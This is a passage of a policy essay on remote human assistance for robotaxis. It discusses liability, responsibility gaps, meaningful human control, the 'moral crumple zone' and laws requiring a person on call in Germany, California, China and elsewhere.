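When an assistant does make a mistake, the company's choice of words may affect who pays. Aurora told Markey that when an assistant suggests something, the driving system "exclusively determines how to safely execute the suggestion". Koopman, in *Laundering Accountability with Embodied AI*, thinks such language helps companies avoid negligence claims. He imagines a shuttle that steers itself along a guide wire and changes one step at a time:

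1. A driver on board uses an accelerator and a brake to obey traffic lights.
2. The driver moves to a remote centre with a video feed and the same controls.
3. The company replaces the pedals with two buttons, "stop" and "go".
4. The shuttle handles most lights alone and asks the remote driver only when it is unsure of the colour.
5. The driver's answer passes through machine-learning software, which has learned to move the shuttle when it receives "go".
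6. The company renames the driver a "remote assistant" and changes nothing else.

Koopman argues that a person who presses "go" at a red light is responsible at every step, and that a new job title can't change this.

The argument works for the last step, but the fourth step does change the job, because the person no longer watches the road or chooses when to act. It would therefore be unfair to hold them responsible for everything the shuttle does. Koopman accepts a similar limit in *Human Roles in AVs and Embodied AI Systems*, where he says that someone who answers a car's question has a safety responsibility for that particular answer, which the employer shares.

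If a passenger tells a human driver that a red light is green, the driver is still accountable for going. A robotaxi can't be accountable, as Koopman points out, so comparing a remote assistant to a helpful passenger doesn't justify calling the assistant's input "advice". If the assistant isn't accountable either, any liability claim has to go to a company.

Labeling remote assistance "advice" probably doesn't protect companies completely. Gallun says remote assistance is in a legal "gray zone" in states such as Texas, where the law names the driving system as the driver, whereas Alabama treats a remote operator of a commercial vehicle like a driver in the cab. A lawyer could also argue that software is defective if it accepts a wrong answer about a red light. The label may therefore turn a simple claim about a careless employee into an expensive one about a defective product, which would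 discourage small claims more than large ones.

In *Agency Laundering and Information Technologies*, Rubel, Castro and Pham (2021) use the term "agency laundering" for cases where people obscure their moral responsibility by inserting technology into their decisions.

The assistant's location also matters if the aim is to hold that person accountable. In his 2026 slides, Koopman asks whether police could give a remote operator a sobriety test and whether a prosecution would require extradition. Both questions apply to the assistants in the Philippines. But a victim who wants compensation can sue the American company without finding the assistant.

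### Whether anybody is to blame

Compensation doesn't settle who, if anyone, deserves blame. In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias described a "responsibility gap". When a machine learns from experience, its makers and operators can't fully predict or control what it will do, so blaming them may be unfair, and the machine can't take the blame itself. *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* (Veluwenkamp, 2022) defines such gaps as situations in which no moral agent is responsible.

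Keeping a human involved looks like an obvious solution. In debates about autonomous weapons, campaigners and governments have called for "meaningful human control", but they have rarely said exactly what it means. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, offer an account with two necessary conditions:

- **Tracking:** the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it, and to the facts that matter to those reasons.
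- **Tracing:** at least one person who designs or uses the system understands what it can do, and also understands that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects.

They explain tracking with software that learned to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies. It did well, but only because most of the wolves were standing in snow. It would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. Testing tracking therefore requires asking what the system would do if the relevant facts were different.

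The same test applies to an assistant who sees a scene for a few seconds. Suppose a car asks whether a school bus has its signals on. A careful assistant would say yes if the lights were flashing and no if they were off, so the car's behaviour would depend on whether children might be crossing. An assistant who says no because other cars are driving past would say no in both cases, so having that person in the loop would add nothing to tracking.

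Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that a person's presence isn't enough for meaningful control. Someone who presses a button by reflex when a light goes on doesn't have it, because they lack the information or the options to do anything else.

Tracing is harder for an assistant to satisfy. The assistant would need to know what the car will do with an answer, including whether its software can catch a mistake, and to accept responsibility for the result. Companies make both less likely when they tell their staff that the software will refuse bad advice and that assistants have no safety role.

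Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe how a gap in responsibility can open in a military unit. The programmers know a weapon's limits but assume that the commanders are responsible for using it well. The commanders accept responsibility but overestimate what the weapon can do. Robotaxis could have the same problem if engineers counted on assistants to answer correctly while assistants counted on the software to reject wrong answers. In that case, adding a person would make the gap harder to notice.

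The person who satisfies the tracing condition doesn't have to be on duty. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that someone can have morally relevant control without being close to the event in space or time. A drunk driver may be unable to steer properly at the moment of a crash, but is responsible for having chosen to drink. Similarly, an executive who releases driving software knows that it will encounter situations nobody has foreseen, but can still decide whether the company has tested the software enough and prepared for its failures.

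This closes much of the responsibility gap that worried Matthias. Some crashes may still happen after everyone has taken reasonable care, and perhaps nobody deserves blame for them. That is also true of some crashes between careful human drivers, and a remote assistant wouldn't change it.

### The moral crumple zone

A person in the loop may also get blame that belongs to someone else. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone", after the front of a car, which crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. The human nearest to a failed system absorbs the blame and so protects the technology and its makers, even though that person may have had very little control over what happened.

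The best-known case in driving is the crash that killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. An Uber test car hit her as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night. Its safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had been looking at a phone. Federal investigators found that the software had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the crash but never correctly identified her as a pedestrian. The software's designers had not properly allowed for people crossing outside a crosswalk, a failure that Koopman and Widen count among the causes of the crash.

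Uber had also cut the crew of its test cars from two people to one some months earlier, and investigators criticised how it supervised its drivers. Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family within weeks of the crash, and in 2019 a prosecutor said there was no basis for criminal charges against the company. Vasquez was charged with negligent homicide, and in 2023 pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation.

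The case fits Elish's metaphor only partly. Vasquez had a steering wheel, a brake and a clear duty to watch the road, so some of the blame was fair. But people are bad at watching a machine that almost never fails, and Uber had chosen to have one person do it alone. Uber paid compensation, and Vasquez, the lowest-ranking person involved, was the only one convicted of a crime.

A remote assistant has far less control than Vasquez had. The assistant sees only part of the scene, for a few seconds, after the software has chosen what to ask. If prosecutors treated the assistant as the driver, the assistant could be blamed for failures they had even less power to prevent than a safety driver. Koopman adds to this risk by suggesting that a Waymo arguably becomes a human-supervised car for "a few tens of seconds" during a request, since a supervisor is normally responsible for everything the car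 does.

Elsewhere he guards against this by saying that it is unjust to make operators scapegoats for an unsafe system, and that assistants and their employers should be accountable only to the degree that they avoidably contributed to harm. By that standard, an assistant who came to work drunk would be accountable, but one who misjudged a blurred picture under a ten-second target mostly would not, and the company that set the target would bear more of the responsibility. To treat its assistants fairly, a company could record exactly what they saw and promise to cover the cost of their honest mistakes.

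### Human oversight as an excuse

Green (2021) argues in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* that a human in the loop can make a bad system look acceptable. He examined 41 policy documents that call for people to oversee government algorithms, such as those used in sentencing or welfare. He concluded that people mostly can't do this job, so the policies create a false sense of security and shift responsibility from the leaders who chose the system to the staff who operate it.

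Green's evidence includes a trial of live facial recognition in London, where police judged the system's matches to be correct three times as often as they really were. In Detroit, police arrested a man because of a clearly wrong match. The technology companies and the police chief blamed the investigators, although the chief admitted the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green thinks the people who chose the system bore more of the responsibility.

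A regulator might approve a robotaxi fleet because a human is always available, without asking how often the cars fail to call that human. The company could cite its remote assistants as a safeguard when it applies for a permit, then blame an assistant's mistake after a crash.

Part of Green's case is that governments adopt algorithms because they predict better than people, and then ask those people to check them. One reply is that remote assistants usually handle situations that a robotaxi couldn't resolve alone, so the human may well be the better judge. This reply is weaker when an assistant approves plans that are nearly always right, because that is much closer to the oversight Green studied.

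His own evidence isn't entirely one-sided either. He cites an evaluation of a child-welfare tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, in which staff overrode many of the algorithm's errors. He also accepts that better design could help, such as having people make a preliminary decision before they see the machine's.

Another argument is that imperfect oversight is better than none. Green wouldn't simply remove people, but he wants an agency to show that its oversight works and get public approval before it uses an algorithm. For robotaxis, this would mean testing remote assistants on realistic requests and publishing their error rates. Good results would justify keeping the assistants for their skill, but if they did badly, keeping them for appearances would do more harm than good.

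### Someone who can answer and act

Police, firefighters, passengers and bystanders sometimes need to tell a robotaxi company something that its car hasn't noticed. According to Koopman, an industry guide lists talking to police and firefighters among the jobs of remote staff. Koopman and Widen record that emergency workers in San Francisco reported at least 55 cases of robotaxis interfering with their work, and that the fire department later put the number at 74. Nobody definitively showed that any of these cases hurt a person, but each took attention away from an emergency.

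A human whom people can reach must also be able to act. *Accountability Sinks*, a post on the blog 250bpm, describes an extreme case from 1999, when 440 ground squirrels arrived at Amsterdam's airport without import papers. Many people were involved, but none of them could correct the mistake. Staff couldn't forward the animals to the customer in Athens, and nobody could send them back, so the staff put them through an industrial shredder.

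Giving robotaxi passengers a person to talk to doesn't necessarily make the company accountable to the public. In early 2026, a Tesla robotaxi drove into a construction site in Austin and got stuck. Its passenger reached a support worker, who confirmed that she could see the problem, and the car took about four minutes to get out. Yoshida points out that outsiders still don't know who, if anyone, was driving it remotely at the time.

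Software could do some of this work better than people. For the dispatchers stuck on Waymo's hotline during the San Francisco blackout, an automated line that checked the caller's identity and moved the car would have been far more useful than waiting in a long queue for a person. The hotline would still need a person when a caller disputes the software's answer or reports something it can't assess, such as a voice coming from under the car.

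That takes very few people. The dispatchers' calls that evening occupied an average of about half a line. By the Erlang formula, three people reserved for those calls could have answered about 98% of them immediately. Emergency calls tend to arrive in clusters, so the real share would have been lower, and the cars would still have needed moving. But a company could afford to keep people reachable even if it had automated everything else. This supports PRESENCE but adds almost nothing to COST.

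### What surveys say about trust

Little direct evidence supports Vogt's view that having a human on call reassures customers. Koopman and Widen cite a 2018 study by Liu and colleagues, which found that people might tolerate self-driving cars that were four to five times as safe as human drivers, but that broad acceptance would take a hundredfold improvement. This suggests that the public demands a lot of self-driving cars, but it doesn't show whether a remote assistant would make people demand less. Green cites research in which people found decisions by algorithms less fair and trustworthy than decisions by humans. Those studies concerned judgements about people, so their findings may not apply to a car choosing a lane.

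Koopman, in *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, expects trust to depend heavily on the kind of harm that cars cause. He imagines that automation cuts American road deaths from 40,000 a year to 10,000, but that every victim is a child in a school crossing, hit by a speeding car that ran a red light. He guesses that the public would be outraged despite the 30,000 lives saved. That seems right, and having a friendly person to talk to by phone wouldn't help. To measure how much people value having someone on call, researchers could describe two fleets with the same safety record, one with people on call and one without, and ask respondents which they would ride in.

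### Permission to break a rule

A car may have to cross a solid line to pass a broken-down lorry, or enter a junction on red to let an ambulance through. Koopman would allow a car to break traffic rules when a reasonable human driver would be justified in breaking them. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, by contrast, say a driving system should always obey the traffic rules that public authorities set, and should sometimes follow unwritten conventions too.

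A remote assistant is a private employee, so their approval of an exception doesn't make an illegal manoeuvre legal. If breaking a rule requires public authority, that authority has to come from a legislature, a regulator or a police officer.

Many exceptions are predictable enough for lawmakers to write in advance. A rule could let a car cross a solid line at low speed to pass a stationary vehicle when the oncoming lane is clear. Software could then apply the rule without asking anyone, and the company would be responsible for any misuse. Koopman and Widen think companies that find a traffic law too restrictive should lobby to change it instead of ignoring it.

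Some exceptions are harder to write down. Green argues that algorithms are least suitable for decisions that weigh conflicting goals in cases nobody can easily classify in advance. Suppose a car can clear the way for an ambulance only by driving over a fire hose that a crew is using. Somebody has to decide which emergency matters more. A firefighter or police officer at the scene has the authority to decide and a better view than a remote assistant, so the company mainly needs to make sure its car will do what they ask.

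## Laws that require a person on call

Germany, Japan and California currently require companies to keep a person available while their driverless vehicles are on the road, however rarely the vehicles need help. The person's duties vary a great deal among the three places.

| Place | Main rule and its status in late 2026 | What a person must be able to do |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | Road Traffic Act, as changed in 2021, and a 2022 ordinance; in force | Approve a manoeuvre or deactivate the vehicle |
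| Japan | Road Traffic Act, as changed from April 2023; in force | Supervise, on board or remotely, and respond to crashes |
| California | Assembly Bill 1777 and new state regulations; in force, with some parts phased in | Answer police and firefighters within 30 seconds |
| Texas | 2025 statute and 2026 regulations | Take calls from first responders |
| Britain | Automated Vehicles Act 2024; operator licensing planned for 2027 | Not yet settled |
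| European Union | 2022 type-approval regulation; in force for small series | Nothing, unless the maker's safety plan relies on a person |
| China | 2023 trial guidelines; a mandatory standard was awaiting approval in July 2026 | Look after no more than three taxis remotely |
| United States (federal) | No standard for remote assistance | Nothing |

A duty to answer the phone supports PRESENCE and costs very little. A limit on vehicles per person has a much larger effect, because companies must add staff as their fleets grow, even if the cars hardly ever request help.

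### Germany's technical supervisor

Every driverless vehicle in regular service in Germany must have a "technical supervisor". The Road Traffic Act defines this as a natural person, so a company can't fill the role. The Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages' *Autonomes Fahren* (2026), a briefing by the German parliament's research service, sets out how the vehicle and the supervisor must work together:

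1. A vehicle that has reached a minimal risk condition suggests possible manoeuvres to the supervisor and sends data about the situation.
2. The supervisor can approve a manoeuvre.
3. The vehicle checks the manoeuvre and refuses it if it would endanger anyone.
4. The supervisor can deactivate the vehicle at any time, and it then brings itself to a safe stop.

Motional described a similar procedure to Markey, but in Germany it is compulsory.

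The supervisor doesn't have to watch the vehicle constantly. The Federal Ministry for Digital and Transport explains in *German and European Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2024) that the supervisor does not replace the driver, but must receive an alert when the vehicle needs an approval or has to be deactivated. Crash victims don't need a supervisor to sue, because the vehicle's registered keeper pays for harm regardless of fault. The keeper must also buy extra liability insurance for the supervisor, according to the Library of Congress (2021).

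It is hard to qualify as a supervisor. The Bundesministerium für Digitales und Verkehr's ordinance, the *Autonome-Fahrzeuge-Genehmigungs-und-Betriebs-Verordnung* (2022), requires a degree or a state technician's qualification in a field such as mechanical or electrical engineering, training from the manufacturer, and a driving licence for that class of vehicle. Anyone with more than three penalty points is ineligible. Supervisors may use helpers without a degree, but the helpers need three years' experience in transport or the motor trade. They must also retrain every year and pass a practical test that includes simulated breakdowns.

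After a vehicle reaches a minimal risk condition, the supervisor must investigate why it stopped and whether it needed to, and record the result, before letting it continue. If the vehicle is endangering or obstructing traffic, somebody must remove it immediately, and the investigation can happen afterwards.

This ties some of the work to the number of stops. Waymo's remote staff helped stopped cars in California 161,824 times in the summer of 2026. If each stop had required a ten-minute investigation, the work would have kept about 12 people busy around the clock. Many of the stops probably wouldn't count as minimal risk conditions under German law, so the workload would be smaller. Germany requires a person on call, but the ordinance's sections on supervision don't limit how many vehicles each supervisor can oversee.

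German law also makes vehicles depend on the radio link to their supervisor. If the link breaks, the vehicle must bring itself to a minimal risk condition, even if its software could have finished the trip safely. A network failure across a city could therefore stop a whole fleet. The rule makes sense for a vehicle that may need help at any moment, but it becomes harder to justify as the software improves.

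Nobody has tested these rules on a fleet the size of Waymo's. The parliamentary research service found in May 2026 that companies had not introduced driverless vehicles in Germany in significant numbers, although many cities had public transport trials. European Union type approval, which lets a manufacturer sell a vehicle across the bloc, was still limited to small series of at most 1,500 vehicles a year, about a third as many as Waymo's recalls covered in November.

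EU rules on remote staff are looser than Germany's. The 2022 type-approval regulation provides for a "remote intervention operator" if the manufacturer's safety concept includes one. That person may help the vehicle but not drive it. A manufacturer could in principle design a vehicle that doesn't rely on a remote operator, but the vehicle would still need a technical supervisor to operate in Germany.

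### California's 30 seconds

California has required cars without a driver on board to have a connection to a person since its first rules for them took effect in 2018. Companies had to certify that each car had a communication link to a remote operator, LAist reported at the time. The California Code of Regulations defined that operator loosely, as someone who might also be able to drive the car or bring it to a safe stop.

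The newer rules are stricter. The California Legislature passed Assembly Bill 1777 in 2024, and its main duties took effect on 1 July 2026. Manufacturers must keep a dedicated telephone line for emergency officials and fit each car with a two-way voice device that lets officials nearby talk to a "remote human operator".

In April 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles added a requirement that companies respond to first responders' calls within 30 seconds (*New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026). According to The Robot Report, the line must be open around the clock, and the person who answers must have "full situational awareness". During the San Francisco blackout, one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on Waymo's hotline.

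Meeting the deadline on an ordinary day should be cheap. Keeping three people on duty for these calls at all times would cost about $790,000 a year at $30 an hour. Waymo's fleet drove 4 million miles a week in early 2026, so at that rate the cost would be less than half a cent a mile. A company would need more people in an emergency, but they would be answering calls from officials, and there are far fewer officials than cars.

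The regulations also require access to a manual override, because a quick answer alone doesn't clear the road. According to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026), each company's plan for first responders must explain how to remove a vehicle from the road.

Emergency officials can also send an electronic message declaring an area off limits. The Robot Report says that companies must then get every car out within two minutes, but according to the DMV's summary, they must only direct their cars to leave within that time. In its *Final Statement of Reasons* (2026), the DMV explains that it reworded the definition after commenters objected that the draft went further than the statute. The difference matters in a blackout, when a company might send the instruction within seconds but its cars can't leave because they are stuck behind one another. Software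 could send the instruction without anyone on duty, so this requirement does little to support PRESENCE.

The California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* defines remote assistants and remote drivers as natural persons. This definition doesn't require a person to answer every request from a car. An AI model that answered requests would not count as a remote assistant, and the DMV might treat it as part of the automated driving system. The company's safety case, the structured argument and evidence it must prepare for its permit, would then have to show that the model was safe. For remote assistance by people, the safety case must describe what triggers a request, how quickly staff respond and what data they see.

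So California's clearest demand for a human concerns a firefighter's call, not a car's request.

The effect of these duties will depend on enforcement. According to a June 2026 background paper by the California Assembly Transportation Committee, the DMV had taken only two actions against manufacturers since it began authorising autonomous vehicles. The new regulations let it restrict a company's fleet size, locations, speed or operating weather, and these restrictions are easier to use than a complete ban. The DMV's November order keeping Waymo off the state's freeways suggests it is willing to impose limits short of suspending a whole service.

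### Texas and the federal government

Texas has also responded to robotaxis getting in the way of emergencies. EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026) reported in June that the state's new regulations would require licensing and emergency response plans. Under Senate Bill 2807, the underlying statute, the plan must tell first responders how to reach a fleet support specialist who is available while the vehicles are operating. Like California's emergency line, this requirement supports PRESENCE but doesn't determine who responds to the cars' requests for guidance.

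The federal government has no standard for remote assistance. Senator Markey's office (2026) announced in March that he had asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) to investigate the companies' practices. He also planned a bill to set standards for where assistants work, what qualifications they need and how long signals may take, and to require companies to report on their operations.

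Standards like these could improve human assistance, but they wouldn't necessarily require a company to provide it. A rule that every assistant must hold an American driving licence, for example, has no effect on a company with no human assistants. Strict rules could even push companies towards AI helpers by making human ones more expensive. If Markey wants to guarantee a human backup, his bill would have to require one explicitly.

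Meanwhile, federal regulators have been removing requirements for equipment that human drivers use. On 30 July 2026 NHTSA gave Zoox, which Amazon owns, federal approval to charge for rides in vehicles without steering wheels. ABC News' *Some robotaxis approved to operate without steering wheels* (2026) reports that Zoox may deploy up to 2,500 of them over two years and still needs state and local approval. In June the agency also proposed allowing robotaxis without brake pedals, a proposal still pending in late July.

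The approval makes sense for ordinary driving, since passengers in a robotaxi aren't supposed to steer, but a car without a steering wheel is harder to move when it gets stuck. When a Waymo blocked an ambulance in Austin, a police officer got in and drove it away, which wouldn't be possible without a steering wheel. Unless the car has some other local control, somebody has to get its software to resume driving, drive it remotely or tow it.

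California's DMV counts a human driver taking the wheel as "manual intervention" in the reports it requires on immobilised vehicles. If the vehicle has no manual controls, support from a remote driver counts instead. This only defines what companies must report, but it shows how removing the wheel can shift work from a person at the scene to a person elsewhere. Removing the wheel also increases dependence on the company, because a police officer who could have moved the car in a minute now has to wait for the company to help.

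A company could reduce the need for remote driving by designing cars that reliably pull out of the way. But if a car's software has failed completely, a remote worker can't fix the problem by sending it suggestions.

### Britain, Japan and China

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires a licensed operator to oversee any trip in which nobody in the vehicle is responsible for driving it. The operator, which can be a company, has general responsibility for detecting problems and responding to them. The Act doesn't yet settle whether a person must be on call. That depends on the licensing regulations, which could require a human in a control room or let an operator show that its software detects and handles problems well enough. The government planned to put the full system into effect in the second half of 2027.

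Japan's law is closer to Germany's. Since April 2023, a company that wants to run a driverless service has needed a designated supervisor and a permit from the local public safety commission. The supervisor can ride in the vehicle or work remotely. A remote supervisor must check that the monitoring equipment is working and end the automated trip if it isn't. After a crash, the supervisor must alert the emergency services and send someone to the scene. One supervisor can cover several vehicles. In the town of Eiheiji, home to Japan's first such service, one person could oversee three slow-moving carts.

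China has the best-known fixed ratio, set in trial guidelines that its Ministry of Transport published in December 2023. The guidelines allow fully autonomous taxis to use remote safety officers in designated areas if the city government agrees, with at least one officer for every three vehicles.

A ratio like this is expensive. If Waymo had been required to have one person on duty for every three of its 3,000 cars in February 2026, it would have had 1,000 people on duty instead of 70. At $30 an hour, they would have cost about $1.26 a mile instead of 9 cents. Chinese wages are lower, but a law can still make remote help expensive when the technology doesn't. Improving the software wouldn't save any of this money, since the ratio doesn't depend on how often cars request help.

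Human Progress described the ratio in the past tense, which suggests that Chinese regulators have relaxed it, but an official text would be stronger evidence. Cities may also apply their own rules. Huang (2026), in *US eyes looser robotaxi rules as China sets national standard*, reported in July that a mandatory national safety standard for automated driving was going through approval. The standard covers driverless cars as well as cars that sometimes hand control back to a driver. Because it would be mandatory, any requirements for remote staff would carry more weight than a number in trial guidelines.

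### Lifts and driverless metros

Lifts once had operators who worked the controls and opened the doors. Automatic controls replaced nearly all of them during the twentieth century, but the law still requires a way to reach a person. Under the EU's Lifts Directive, a lift car must have two-way communication with a rescue service at all times. The main American safety code, ASME A17.1, also requires a two-way link to people who can respond to an emergency.

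A lift moves in a closed shaft and meets very few new situations. The law still requires a link to a person on call because a trapped passenger needs someone to talk to and someone to send help. This is the best evidence that a legal requirement for a person can outlast the technical problem that once made one necessary.

It is also a good example of PRESENCE without much COST. If 100,000 lifts each produced one ten-minute emergency call a year, the calls would keep about two people busy on average. A call centre would need a few more people to answer promptly, but far fewer than one operator per lift.

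The comparison between lifts and robotaxis fails in several ways. A lift stuck between floors doesn't block an ambulance in the street, the person who answers the call rarely has to judge a traffic scene, and the technician usually finds a familiar kind of fault. Lifts do have surges in demand for help, though. In the blackout of August 2003, firefighters in New York had to free people from hundreds of stalled lifts. Staff could reassure passengers by telephone but couldn't free them remotely.

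Driverless metros keep more staff than lifts do. Staff in a control room watch the line, speak to passengers and deal with problems such as a stalled train or someone on the track. Some systems also have staff on the trains. London's Docklands Light Railway has run without drivers in normal service since 1987, but each train still carries a member of staff who can drive it if necessary.

This is weaker support for permanent human help than it might look, because a train can carry hundreds of passengers, so one employee adds little to the cost per passenger. A robotaxi company with one employee per car would be back to paying for a taxi driver. The metro's control room is a closer match for robotaxis, since a few people there can look after many trains.

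A metro control room has a much easier job than a robotaxi assistance centre. A metro operator owns the track, decides which trains may use it and can keep most other people off it. In an emergency it can stop every train on a line, usually without blocking other traffic. A robotaxi company can't control the cyclists, roadworks and fire engines it shares the street with. If metros still need staff even with these advantages, robotaxis probably won't be able to do without them soon. But the number of staff a metro needs is a poor guide to how many a robotaxi fleet would need.

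### Whether falling request rates could end these rules

Regulators have already loosened some of the rules. California's DMV first proposed requiring a special permit for both remote drivers and remote assistants. The final version requires one only for remote drivers, while assistants need a valid driving licence, according to Sidley's *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). If China has relaxed its ratio, that is a bigger change because it directly reduces the number of people a company must employ, but neither change removes the person altogether.

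In *Rechtsrahmen für autonomes Fahren zukunftsfest gestalten* (2026), Germany's digital industry association, Bitkom, similarly proposes letting a company act as technical supervisor, with clearly assigned roles for its staff. Bitkom argues that this would make larger fleets practical. It also wants the government to clarify that a vehicle can still meet the requirement for deactivation "at any time" if its connection drops briefly, for example while it switches between mobile networks.

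The second request is reasonable, because short interruptions are hard to avoid and stopping a car for each one could create more danger than it prevents. The first could have larger consequences. Once a company can be the supervisor, as Britain's operators can, the law no longer guarantees that a particular human approves each manoeuvre. The company might give more of the work to software and keep a small staff for difficult cases. But Bitkom isn't asking Germany to abolish supervision, and it recommends California's system for communicating with emergency crews as a model.

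A low request rate is a strong argument against a fixed ratio of staff to cars. If each car needs one minute of help a month, there is little reason to pay one person for every three cars. Regulators could instead require a company to answer 99% of requests within a certain time, and test whether it can do so when hundreds of cars stop at the same time. The company would then save money by improving its software, but would still have to prepare for emergencies.

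Regulators would need good data to set such a rule. California's DMV has stopped collecting disengagement reports because it decided that they gave no meaningful insight into safety. Its new reports cover system failures, immobilised vehicles and hard braking. Counts of immobilised vehicles should help, but they would miss many requests for remote assistance, as the state's existing stoppage counts do.

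How often cars request help matters much less for emergency lines, because a firefighter may need to reach someone about a car that never sent a request. Germany's supervisor also has a purpose beyond answering requests. The ministry traces the role partly to United Nations recommendations on automated vehicles, particularly those about deactivating them. A person who must be able to switch off a vehicle has to be available even if it never sends a request.

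The legal form of each rule also affects how easily it could be removed. China's ratio is in trial guidelines, which a ministry can revise. Germany's requirement for an engineering qualification is in an ordinance, but its requirement for a natural person is in the Road Traffic Act, which only parliament can amend. California's requirement for a remote human operator is also in a statute, so the DMV can't remove it by rewriting its own regulations.

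So far, California has made its requirement stricter as driverless cars have become more capable. In 2018 companies had to certify that each car had a communication link to a remote operator, and by 2026 a person had to answer within 30 seconds. Texas is tightening its rules after robotaxis blocked first responders. A larger fleet can cause more incidents even if each car improves, and lawmakers notice a blocked ambulance more readily than a drop in how often cars request help.

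Regulators have approved cars without steering wheels, which shows that they will drop a requirement when its purpose disappears. A robotaxi has no driver to use a steering wheel, but there will still be passengers, police officers and firefighters to use an emergency line after the software improves. Even if lawmakers let an automated system answer first, they would probably still require a human for callers it couldn't help, as they do for lifts.
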